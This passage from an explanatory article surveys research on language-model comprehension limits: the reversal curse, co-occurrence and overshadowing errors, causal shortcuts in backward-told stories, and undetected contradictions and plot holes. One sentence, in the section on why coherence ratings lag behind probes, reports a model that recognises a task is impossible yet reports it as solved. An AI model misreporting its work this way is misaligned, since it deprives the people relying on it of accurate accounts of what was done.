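Llama and Gemma, like most current language models, are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B), each working on the output of the one below. To find out which layers held the new knowledge, the researchers reset some layers' weights to their values from before fine-tuning and tested the model again. They started with the first layer and reset one more at a time until they reached the last, then did the same from the last layer to the first. If the score collapsed when they reset a certain layer, the changes in that layer mattered.

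After training on plain text, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. Those changes made no difference to questions that need reasoning, which depended on the lowest third of the layers. After training on indirect text, accuracy on simple questions also depended on the lowest third. The pairing of the names and the usable fact therefore seem to be largely separate inside the model, which the question scores alone could not have shown.

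The training loss may explain why a model trained on plain text learns the pairing but not the fact. Once the model has learned the pairing, its loss on "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" is about as low as it can go, so training has nothing left to correct. Zhang, Li and Wu's remedy, which they call active forgetting, is to remove the pairing. They fine-tune on plain text, reset the upper two thirds of the layers, and fine-tune on the same text again. The reset raises the loss, which gives the lower layers another chance to learn.

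For Llama 3 8B, this raised multiple-choice scores from 58.2 to 71.3 and scores on two-step questions from 38.8 to 51.2. On the Wikipedia facts the gain was about five points, and for the 70B model about two. These results fall well short of those from indirect text, but the method doesn't require rewriting the training text.

Training only the lower layers from the start did not work, with scores of 51.2 on multiple choice and 40.5 on two-step questions. The researchers think the model stores the pairing in the lower layers when no other layers can change. If so, these models usually store pairings in the middle layers but can also store them elsewhere.

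### Toronto, and a singer from North Korea

Zhang, Li and Wu mention a better-known example of the same weakness, in which a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Canada" appears more often with "Toronto" than with "Ottawa". The example is a hypothetical one from Kang and Choi's *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023).

The real errors in Kang and Choi's study are similar, though. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, named Google as the owner of Bell Labs. In its training text, Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia, the actual owner, in 1,744. In 38 per cent of all GPT-J's errors, the word it gave co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. The share was 95 per cent where the right answer ranked lowest by co-occurrence, but almost any wrong answer would co-occur more often in those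 cases, so the overall figure is more informative.

Larger models got more facts right, but accuracy still fell when the subject and the answer appeared together less often, even in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Part of this drop is expected, because a model has fewer chances to learn a fact that its training text rarely mentions.

A strong association can also drown out part of a question. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a definition for prompts that contain two conditions, A and B. A overshadows B when

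P(answer | A and B) ≈ P(answer | A),

so that B might as well not be there. If B is the word "not", this is a negation ratio near 1. Semantic leakage gives an irrelevant word too much influence, and overshadowing gives a relevant one too little.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (not the Zhang and Li who invented Andoria), describe a model that answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked about a famous singer in North Korea, because the country overshadowed the profession. To study this effect in a controlled setting, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements in which a common pattern competed with a rarer one. The rate of overshadowing rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of common to rare statements, so going from 5:1 to 50:1 added as much as going from 10:1 to 100:1. It rose in the same way with the share of the prompt that the two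 patterns had in common, and with the size of the model.

These errors appeared even though every statement in the training text was true, so cleaning up the text would not remove them. The same team instead improved results on three tests by 13.1 to 27.9 per cent with a program that compares the model's predictions with and without the neglected words, then amplifies whatever those words contribute. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the trend with size continues in the far larger models of 2026.

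### Facts that run in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a language model often can't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*". When the training text put the description before the name, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the text put the name first, the model gave the right description for a name 50.0 per cent of the time and never gave the right name for a description. In that last case, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

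GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son when asked about her. This result is less certain than the one from GPT-3, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it to withhold personal information.

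The failure concerns what a model has stored in its weights. When given "A is B" in the prompt, GPT-4 easily worked out "B is A". So if the story about Ruth and the shed is in the prompt, reversing the relation in a question should not by itself make a model lose track of whose sister Ruth is.

Swapping two names does not always produce a valid question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test must use the inverse of the relation, and that the original fact must support that inverse. "Which city is famous for its lion?" is a doubtful reversal by that standard, since a model could reasonably name a real city. Zhang, Li and Wu's plain statements also included both orders of the names. Their score of 52.5 on reverse questions therefore can't be compared directly with Berglund's results near zero.

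More training text reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that it persists even after trillions of tokens because many facts are so rare that the text never states them the other way round. They addressed this by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their usual order.

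Later work has mostly attributed reversal failures to word order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated the order of the words from the meaning of the relation, and concluded that the failures do not come from misunderstanding inverse relations. When training included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues added training sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. A model with a billion weights then answered up to half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

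A model that passes a reversal test may still not store the fact as one fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on facts about fictional celebrities. With ordinary next-token training, it scored near zero on reversals, although half the facts in the training text appeared in both directions. They then put a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence, so the model sometimes had to predict the name from the description. Accuracy on reversals rose to 45.0 per cent, but fell to zero when they never blanked out the name.

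Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. The activity differed widely, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on that activity) could not distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between a fact and an unrelated one. This suggests that the model had learned the reverse as a separate fact, without linking it to the original. The probe could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link may exist.

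### From 40 facts to a whole training corpus

A model that learned only "Andoria goes with Copperton" could predict Zhang, Li and Wu's plain text as well as one that had learned the fact, because the text contained 40 facts, no sentence with "not" in it, and only one kind of relation between a country and a city. Real text about France says that Paris is the capital, that Lyon isn't, that Marseille is older and that the president lives in Paris. A model with only the pairing would predict many of those sentences badly, so pretraining (the initial training on next-word prediction) pushes it towards learning the fact. Zhang, Li and Wu similarly suggest that models may learn common facts well in pretraining because those facts appear in enough variations.

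The variations have to be of the right kind. Berglund's training text included 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order, and they did not help the model recall the fact in reverse. Rare facts are also less likely to appear in enough different forms. The invented countries are therefore a better guide to what a model has learned about an obscure village than to what it has learned about Paris.

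The experiment also did not let the models write out intermediate steps. A reasoning model could in principle write "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" and then answer a simple question about Copperton, which models had learned to do perfectly from plain text. Zhang, Li and Wu cite earlier work suggesting that writing out steps does not solve the problem, but that work is from 2023 and predates current reasoning models.

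*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026, first released in October 2025) provides evidence that training can teach a model more than which words occur together. The researchers trained small models from scratch on transcripts of people talking with young children, which include notes on what is happening in the room. Every word had two separate tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the models started with no information linking "book" in "takes book from mother" to "book" in "what's that? a book".

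To test whether the model had learned the connection, the researchers gave it a scene in which a child asks for a new book, followed by the words "I love this". They then replaced the book in the scene with something else, such as a toy, and measured how much the probability of the spoken word "book" changed. If the probability were 0.04 with the book and 0.01 with the toy (invented figures), the gain would be log(0.04 / 0.01), or about 1.4. They averaged this gain over 100 nouns, each with ten scenes and 99 replacements.

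Early in training, co-occurrence accounted for much of the result, with larger gains for words whose two tokens had often appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens. Later this relationship weakened while the average gain kept growing. This happened in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer design. In LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size summary, gains were small and tracked co-occurrence more and more closely. In a further experiment that used photographs instead of written notes, transformers showed the same pattern more weakly.

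Wu and colleagues traced the connection to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. In a 12-layer model, certain heads around the seventh and eighth layers carried information from the object in the scene to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. Switching off those heads made the model worse at predicting the right word, while switching off the same number of other heads at random made almost no difference. Zhang, Li and Wu found only pairings in the middle layers, but they were studying facts stored in the weights, whereas these heads look something up in the text at hand.

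The link with co-occurrence may also weaken simply because rare words catch up with common ones as training goes on. Counts would then explain less of the difference between them, even if the model learned every word from the words around it. The experiment on switching off heads is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the model looks up the particular object in the scene. But none of the scenes had a child who did not want the book, so it doesn't show whether the models would have passed the test with "is not" that Llama failed.

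## Reading cause and effect in short narratives

The models that learned about Andoria had to rely on facts stored in their weights. A story can instead state every causal link, so the reader doesn't need to know them beforehand. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred causes from the text, and found that they often relied on shortcuts. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to Llama 3.1 and a reasoning model.

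### Building stories from chains

A causal chain graph is a row of events joined by arrows, in which each event causes the next:

rain → plants growing → more oxygen in the air.

Each event also indirectly causes everything further along the chain, so rain is a cause of the extra oxygen.

The researchers had a model invent 100 to 1,000 events at a time, picked some at random and joined them into chains of 4 to 20. The model then wrote one sentence for each link in a chain, worded so that the link would pass the counterfactual test for causation. This produced about 2,500 short narratives, each with a known causal chain.

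Three graduate students checked a sample of 150 narratives. Two students read each one, with a list of its events, and tried to rebuild the chain. Both got it exactly right in 98 per cent of cases.

The models then answered yes-or-no questions of the form "Did A cause B?" about pairs of events from each narrative. Indirect causes counted.

### A fundraiser, a wine tasting and an art exhibition

In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. GPT-4o's backward version starts with the fundraiser, which was possible because the wine tasting had attracted generous patrons. The next sentence attributes the tasting to the exhibition, which had drawn a sophisticated audience. The wording makes both causal links explicit.

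GPT-4o did very well on narratives that told causes before effects. It did much worse when effects came first, often mistaking the first event told for the cause. Asking it to reason step by step or putting solved examples in the prompt did not help much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1 showed the same gap. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) also found that models of that generation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were sensitive to word order when identifying causes.

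Training on next-word prediction could easily produce this shortcut. Writers tend to describe events in the order they happened, so the first event mentioned is usually a good guess for the cause. A model that uses this guess will do well on most stories without relying much on the word "because".

Accuracy on the backward narratives also tended to fall as the chains grew longer, possibly because models lose track of early events. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025), models had to say why a loud noise occurred at the end of a short story. When the story presented an early cause as a completed action ("she lit the fuse" rather than "she was lighting the fuse", to invent an example), models named it less often than people did. The paper suggests that the models may have lost track of the early event or relied too heavily on what is typical.

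### The stressful job that led to happiness

Art exhibitions and wine tastings have no usual causal order. To see what happens when a story contradicts a model's knowledge from training, the researchers asked for pairs of events in which the effect is the opposite of the normal one. In one pair, a stressful job leads to increased happiness. In another, lack of sleep leads to improved cognitive function. They then wove the two pairs into a single chain:

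stressful job → lack of sleep → increased happiness → improved cognitive function.

In the resulting narrative, a woman's demanding job causes her to lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful at work, and the cheerfulness seems to improve her thinking. The correct answer to "Did the stressful job lead to increased happiness?" is yes, because the job caused the lost sleep that made her cheerful. The events appear in causal order, so even a model that always took the earlier event as the cause would answer correctly.

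But GPT-4o generally answered "no" to questions of this kind. When it reasoned step by step, it often noted that the link was in the narrative, called it "not logical and counter-intuitive", and then gave the wrong answer. Yamin and colleagues report that this happened even when they told the model to ignore outside information.

They repeated the test with chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from Wikipedia and other web pages. GPT-4o wrote some of the narratives, and the researchers assembled others from sentences on those pages. They also asked GPT-4o, without the narrative, whether each cause typically had the effect in question. A conflict arose when the narrative contained a link that GPT-4o did not expect, such as one from streambank erosion to higher prices. The 2024 version gives these percentages of correct answers for GPT-4o:

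| Narrative | Causes told first | Causes first, step by step | Effects told first | Effects first, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, no conflict | 97.9 | 97.9 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| Written by GPT-4o, conflict | 65.5 | 80.5 | 45.6 | 67.8 |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 95.5 | 96.1 | 92.4 | 91.6 |
| Web sentences, conflict | 48.0 | 59.6 | 27.4 | 49.4 |

When stories were told backwards, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 2 or 3 points if the causal links matched what it had learned in training, but by about 20 points if they conflicted with it. In ordinary stories, GPT-4o could therefore answer correctly without following the text, which hid its reliance on the order of events. Its accuracy of 27.4 per cent in the last row is far below the 50 per cent or so that guessing would give. Accuracy on the conflicting links also fell as the chains grew longer.

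On the invented narratives that contradicted general knowledge, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than the smaller Llama models. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned more knowledge and so had more to override. The CauseNet results don't fully fit this explanation, because GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B on conflicting links (67.2 against 61.4 on narratives written by GPT-4o, in the 2026 version).

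The results on web sentences warrant some caution. One backward narrative is meant to express the chain from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger. It begins with a sentence about bullies whose anger comes from rejection, then turns to lenders who reject people with bad credit. These are two different kinds of rejection, so a reader could reasonably deny that bankruptcy caused the anger.

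### Writing out the whole chain

The same models did much better when the researchers asked them to write out the entire causal graph. The researchers then answered the questions themselves by following the arrows. On invented stories told backwards, this method was about 50 per cent more accurate than asking the models the questions directly, and as accurate as it was on stories told forwards.

It also helped when the story contradicted general knowledge. In the 2026 version, GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicting links from CauseNet rose from 67.2 to 98.7 on narratives it had written and from 52.1 to 93.2 on web sentences. (That version treated about 5 per cent of links as conflicts, compared with 39 per cent of pairs in 2024, so its figures differ from those in the table.)

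The researchers then gave GPT-4o both the narrative and the chain it had built, and explained that each event in the chain was a cause of every event after it. To answer a question, the model only had to check which of two events came earlier in the chain. Yet the improvement disappeared on the backward narratives. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that building the chain forces a model to work through the whole story, and that the model returns to the shortcut when it sees the narrative again.

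Part of the improvement may come from the format of the task. The prompt for the CauseNet narratives required a single chain containing every event. A model may answer "no" when asked directly whether streambank erosion can raise prices, but in a single chain it has to place one before the other. If a story tells its causes first, copying the events in order produces a perfect chain. The scores of 98.7 and 93.2 came from such stories, so this shortcut, which fails on backward stories, could have produced them.

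Backward stories are a better test, because copying the order of the text would get every arrow wrong. GPT-4o's success on the backward stories it wrote itself is good evidence that it could work out the causal order when the wording was plain. The evidence from web text is mixed. In the paper's 2024 version, GPT-4o's graphs of backward stories gave the right answer for 84.3 per cent of conflicting links in narratives it had written, but only 53.1 per cent in web sentences. In the 2026 version, graphs from backward stories were competitive with those from forward stories on both kinds of text.

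The researchers also tested stories with branching causes. In one example, heavy rain causes a power outage and floods the streets, and the dead traffic lights and blocked roads together cause a traffic jam. Models did only slightly worse on these stories than on simple chains, and with these stories, writing out the graph did not significantly improve their results.

The comparison with people is also incomplete. The graduate students rebuilt chains from a list of events, a task the models also did well. They did not answer the yes-or-no questions, so their score of 98 per cent does not measure how often people would let general knowledge override the story. People are prone to this too. Psychologists have long known that people tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

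### The right answer inside the model

A model may give a wrong answer because it failed to work out the right one, or because it worked out the right one but didn't use it. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked for evidence of unused right answers in the internal activity of Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and Qwen2.5 models with half a billion to 72 billion weights. They used 80 questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for example by describing a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer.

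The models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35 and 53 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained a probe to read the answer from a model's internal activity, using only questions that agree with common sense. On questions that contradict common sense, the probe found the right answer at least 96.9 per cent of the time in every model. It made no mistakes on the largest Qwen model, although that model's own answers were no better than those of smaller models.

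Scores close to 50 per cent look more like guessing than reverting to common sense, which is how Ding and Zhang describe the models' answers. A model that always reverted to common sense would get nearly all of these questions wrong. GPT-4o's 27.4 per cent on backward web text is stronger evidence that knowledge from training can override a story.

A probe may also pick up information that a model never uses, so the researchers altered the model's internal activity to test this. In Qwen2.5 7B, they removed the pattern that distinguished a common-sense question from the same question with cause and effect swapped. This eliminated 96 per cent of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions, while removing a random pattern had almost no effect. The model therefore uses the pattern that distinguishes the questions. But strengthening that pattern did not reliably change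 the yes-or-no answers, so the link between this information and the model's final answers is still unclear.

For plainly worded stories, then, the evidence suggests that the models had the ability but did not reliably use it. This is still a serious limitation, because GPT-4o could write out a correct chain and then answer without using it.

### Reasoning models

Yamin and colleagues found that the gap between forward and backward stories closed with GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model also did significantly better than older ones when a story contradicted general knowledge. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step brought a much smaller gain (from 67.2 to 73.1 on conflicting links in its own narratives, in the paper's 2026 version), and the same request lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score. This suggests that training a model to reason helps far more than prompting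 it to.

GPT-5 Thinking made some mistakes on forward stories, where many of the older models made none. The researchers take this as a sign that it was reasoning rather than using a shortcut. That inference seems weak, because a model can make mistakes for many reasons. Its results on backward stories are much better evidence of reasoning. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026) found that reasoning models still had trouble recognising incoherent stories.

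Long documents were also difficult for the reasoning models of late 2025. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 academic papers that each contained a diagram of causes and effects. They removed the diagrams and asked ten models to reconstruct them from the text, telling each model how many events to include. The texts averaged about 40,000 characters, and the diagrams averaged 25 events and 37 links.

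Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an F1 score of 0.535. F1 combines precision (how much of what a model lists is valid) with recall (how much of the original it recovers), and a perfect score is 1. GPT 5.2 scored 0.510, Gemini 3 Pro 0.501 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.295. Most of the links Opus 4.5 drew were valid (precision 0.853 for links alone), but it missed most of those in the diagrams (recall 0.305).

Models did worse when a text left more of its causes implicit. A sports report might mention extra training, a better mood at warm-ups and surprisingly good results, and leave the reader to connect them. Models still scored poorly when the researchers gave them the events and asked only for the links, so spotting the events was not the main difficulty.

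Some of the missing links may result from flaws in the test. About 12 per cent of the events in the diagrams do not appear in the text, and two experts could reasonably draw different diagrams from the same paper. A low recall score therefore doesn't always mean that a model has missed a cause a careful reader would have found.

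## Noticing when a story contradicts itself

In 2022, a programmer at a company that used language models to write fiction described problems with a character called Sally. The text stated several times that Sally was a man, but when Sally spoke a few lines later, OpenAI's GPT-3 still gave the pronoun "she" a probability of about 100 per cent. In a second example, Sally had no arms, but after three friends waved hello one after another, GPT-3 made Sally wave too.

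The programmer explained both mistakes. Most Sallys are women, so "she" is usually the right pronoun, though not in this story. And once three people have waved, a fourth wave continues the pattern. GPT-3 is long out of date, but both explanations describe associations that help any model predict ordinary text.

A human author can catch such a slip on rereading. A model could too, if it noticed contradictions in finished text. Two groups of researchers have tested whether models notice them, using stories that each contain one contradiction.

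### A vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, first released in December 2025, borrows its method from reading psychology. Each story has two versions. In one version of Mary's story, she has never worried about her diet. In the other, she is a health nut who has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. In both, she orders a cheeseburger and fries. The introduction, the order and the ending are the same word for word, so any difference in how a model treats the order must come from the earlier description.

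The psychologists Albrecht and O'Brien, who devised most of the scenarios, found in 1993 that readers notice such conflicts at once, even when the conflicting sentence fits the lines just before it. The readers evidently remembered what they had learned about the character earlier.

Eighteen of the 25 story pairs came from a 2024 psychology experiment. The team wrote the other seven with help from Claude and revised them with psychologists. It then gave the pairs to six open models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and two small reasoning models, Qwen3 8B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The team could not use closed models such as GPT-5 because the method requires access to a model's internal activity.

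The simplest measurement was perplexity, which comes directly from the training loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token).

The less expected the words in a sentence are, the higher the sentence's perplexity. If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the sentence would have a perplexity of 10. In all six models, the sentence with the conflict had a higher average perplexity after the contradictory description than after the harmless one. Perplexity correctly distinguished the two versions between 69 and 88 per cent of the time.

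The team also trained probes on the models' internal activity at the last token of that sentence. They used nine tenths of the stories, labelled coherent or incoherent, for training and tested the probes on the rest. They kept both versions of each story on the same side of this split, so no probe was tested on a story after training on its other version. In every model the probes classified at least 80 per cent of the stories correctly, and in the largest one 96 per cent.

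At the last token of the story, probes did much worse. Finally, the team asked each model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt. Here are the results, with probe accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Probe at the conflict | Probe at the end | Rating of coherent version | Rating of incoherent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
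| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 85.0 | 60.0 | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 84.2 | 62.5 | 6.17 | 5.00 |

Qwen2.5 7B gave almost the same rating whether or not Mary was a vegetarian. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest gap, which the paper reports as 1.66 points, although the two averages it prints differ by 1.86. Even that model rated the incoherent stories above 4, the middle of the scale. Asking for a plain "true" or "false" did not help.

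### Why the ratings lag behind the probes

The drop in signal between the conflict and the end of the story has two possible explanations. The signal may fade as the model reads on, or it may stay at the word "fries", where it arose. In the second case, attention heads could still retrieve it if a later question required it, but a probe that looks only at the last token would miss it. The two large models kept the strongest signal at the end, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also gave the most discriminating ratings. This fits the idea that smaller models lose the information.

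The comparison between probes and ratings somewhat favours the probes, though. The team trained each probe on labelled examples and applied it to the one sentence where the contradiction appeared. A model that rates a whole story has to find that sentence and decide how much one odd event should count against an otherwise orderly story. The team also didn't ask people to rate the same stories, and a human reader might well give the story about Mary's lunch a 5, since vegetarians do lapse. One of the three wordings of the question was also muddled, because it asked for the story's "quality" on a scale from poor to high coherence.

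But these objections don't explain why Qwen2.5 7B's averages differed by only 0.02. Some of the models had information about the conflict that barely affected their ratings, much as Ding and Zhang's models had the answers to causal questions they then got wrong. Outside fiction, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) describes a related failure in which a model recognises that a task is impossible but reports it as solved.

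Reasoning before answering made little difference. Qwen3 8B, which reasons first, rated the two versions further apart than Qwen2.5 7B did, but its ratings distinguished them only slightly more often, 73.7 against 72.0 per cent of the time. Its written reasoning shows one source of trouble. In one story, a man named Bill exercises before and after his walks, which the model described as "a bit odd" because the walks might already be his exercise. Both models are small, so these results are little evidence of what a large reasoning model would do.

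### Rain in the desert

The conflicts were of two kinds. In 15 stories, a character acts against an established trait. Mary does this, as does a woman who is fond of dogs but hides from one in fear. In the other ten, an event clashes with the setting. For example, the Smiths go on holiday to the desert and get caught in a rainstorm, whereas in the coherent version they go to the rainforest.

Probes were generally better at detecting conflicts with the setting. The team attributes this to knowledge the models gained in training. Training text describes thousands of dry deserts, but a model can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from this story. If that is right, the models were partly checking the story against general knowledge when they should have been checking it against its own earlier statements. GPT-4o made the same mistake when it rejected the idea that a stressful job could make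 someone happy.

The perplexity figures support this less well than the paper suggests. In Llama 3.1 70B, average perplexity rose from 16.0 to 31.3 when the setting was wrong and from 6.3 to 11.7 when the trait was wrong. The first increase is almost three times as large, but perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the increase in loss depends on the ratio, and perplexity nearly doubled in both cases. In two of the six models, the ratio was higher for traits. The remaining evidence comes from the probes, which the team had to train and test on 15 pairs of one kind and ten of the other.

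Human readers spent about as long on the critical sentence in both kinds of story, 1,968 milliseconds for settings and 1,914 for traits. The paper takes this as a sign that people don't share the models' preference. But the relevant measure is how much longer readers spend on the sentence when it contradicts the story than when it fits, and there was too little data to test whether that differed between the two kinds.

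Rain in the desert is rare but does happen, so it is unclear whether a story that includes it contradicts itself. A model that detected only unlikely events would do well on such a story, and perhaps on all 25.

To separate surprise from contradiction, the team also used versions that explain the conflict away. In Mary's story, her friend Joan has overheard people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary, so the cheeseburger no longer contradicts anything. Probes could barely distinguish these stories from the incoherent ones. Their accuracy at the model's best-performing layer ranged from 41 to 64 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

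The paper concludes that the models may register an unexpected event rather than an incoherent one, but its figures don't entirely fit that reading. If the probes detected only surprise, and Mary's order was still surprising after the explanation, they should have easily separated the explained stories from the coherent ones, but they scored only 43 to 54 per cent. The explained stories seem to fall between the coherent and incoherent ones and to be hard to distinguish from either. Something similar may be true of people, since earlier experiments found that this sort of explanation reduces the disturbance for human readers without removing it.

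### A definition of a continuity error

Twenty-five short stories that psychologists designed for the laboratory can't settle how well models read fiction. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a larger test from published tales. It concerns plot holes, and in particular continuity errors, which they define by logic. If F is the set of statements that are true in a story f, then a statement e is a continuity error when

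isTrue(f, F without e) ⟹ isTrue(f, not e).

In other words, the rest of the story implies that e is false. Suppose Ruth drops the only key to the shed into the lake, but that evening she takes it from her pocket and unlocks the door. If e is the sentence about the evening, the rest of the story implies that the key is under water, so she can't have had it in her pocket.

Under this definition, either of two contradictory statements could be the mistake, though readers usually blame the later one. A reader could just as well disregard the sentence about the lake and conclude from the unlocked door that Ruth never dropped the key. When Dr Watson's war wound moves from his arm to his leg between two Sherlock Holmes stories, either story could be wrong.

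Few contradictions follow from the printed words alone. Ruth's depends on the assumption that keys stay at the bottom of lakes. Sclar and colleagues therefore extend the definition with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that whatever readers believe about the real world also holds in a story, unless the story gives them grounds to think otherwise. Conan Doyle never needed to write that Baker Street is closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, because readers can assume that his London is laid out like the real one. A model that looks for continuity errors therefore has to apply its knowledge from training, except where the story departs from it.

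They regard continuity errors as the most general kind of plot hole, since a character who acts out of character contradicts what the story has established about them. Some holes are hard to fit into this scheme. The wolf meets Little Red Riding Hood in the forest, lets her go, and runs ahead to eat her grandmother first. The tale never explains why he doesn't eat the girl on the spot, but nothing in it contradicts his restraint, so a test for continuity errors could miss the problem.

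### How to plant one

Stories with well-known plot holes would make a poor test, because models have probably read the discussions of them. The researchers planted new ones in old stories instead, mostly with GPT-4o doing the work:

1. The model divides a story into three acts.
2. It lists the facts that the first act establishes and scores how much each matters to the rest. The program keeps those of middling importance, since a trivial change would alter nothing and a drastic one would wreck the story.
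3. GPT-4 Turbo, which did better at this step, rewrites the story as if one of these facts were false.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. It discards stories with no changes or more than five, then shows GPT-4o the altered lines and asks five times whether they create an error. At least four answers must be yes.
6. At least three people read each surviving story, and a majority has to agree that the error is real.

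In one of the stories, an Irish tale, girls feed Michael Hart by the fire in a strange house. They then go out, and he does not see them again. Two men carry in a corpse and make him roast it. In the altered version, the girls are back without explanation and stay close to him because they can see he is afraid.

Some of the planted errors are more debatable. One passage praises Sir Launcelot for his courtesy and his pleasure in other knights' success. In the altered ending, set many years later, his aloofness and pursuit of personal glory are partly to blame for the tension at court. The benchmark counts this as a contradiction, but a reader could also conclude that he changed with age.

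People accepted about 70 per cent of the stories that reached them. The researchers combined the 207 they kept with 207 unaltered stories, for a total of 414 stories averaging 731 words. A second set contains 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words, 97 of them with a planted error. Paid readers checked only a third of these tales, and the paper's lead author checked the rest.

### Matching people on short stories

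A model first had to say whether a story contained a continuity error. If it said yes, it had to quote the sentences that contained the error and the sentences they contradicted. The location score gave credit for a correct "no error", or for a correct "yes" with at least one right sentence of each kind. A model that always answered "no error" would score about 50 per cent on both the yes-or-no question and the location score.

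For comparison, nine undergraduates studying English read 50 of the short stories, with three of them answering on each. These are the main results, in per cent:

| | Short stories: accuracy | Short stories: location | Long stories: accuracy | Long stories: location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 76 | 68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73 | 66 | 54 | 37 |
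| o1, medium effort | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 38 | 53 | 16 |
| Always "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on short stories, but with a different mix of mistakes. It caught 83 per cent of the planted errors, while the students caught 64 per cent. But only 73 per cent of the errors it reported were real, compared with 84 per cent of the students'. That works out to Sonnet wrongly finding errors in nearly a third of the sound stories, and the students in about one in eight. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, was right 96 per cent of the time when it reported an error, but it missed more than half of the planted errors.

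The students mostly went wrong by overlooking a detail. When the researchers read the explanations from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found errors of interpretation that people seldom made. The models mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency, lost track of who was still alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. These mistakes suggest that the models could easily find pairs of statements that look incompatible but could not reliably judge whether both could be true in the story.

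Results from a much simpler program support this view. The program compared every pair of sentences in isolation and flagged the story if any two seemed to contradict each other. Almost any story contains such a pair, so the program flagged nearly all of them, and its location score was 4 per cent.

Some apparent false alarms were correct, because the old tales evidently contain some plot holes. When people examined 37 errors that Sonnet had reported in unaltered stories, they agreed that eight were real. The researchers left those stories out of the final scores.

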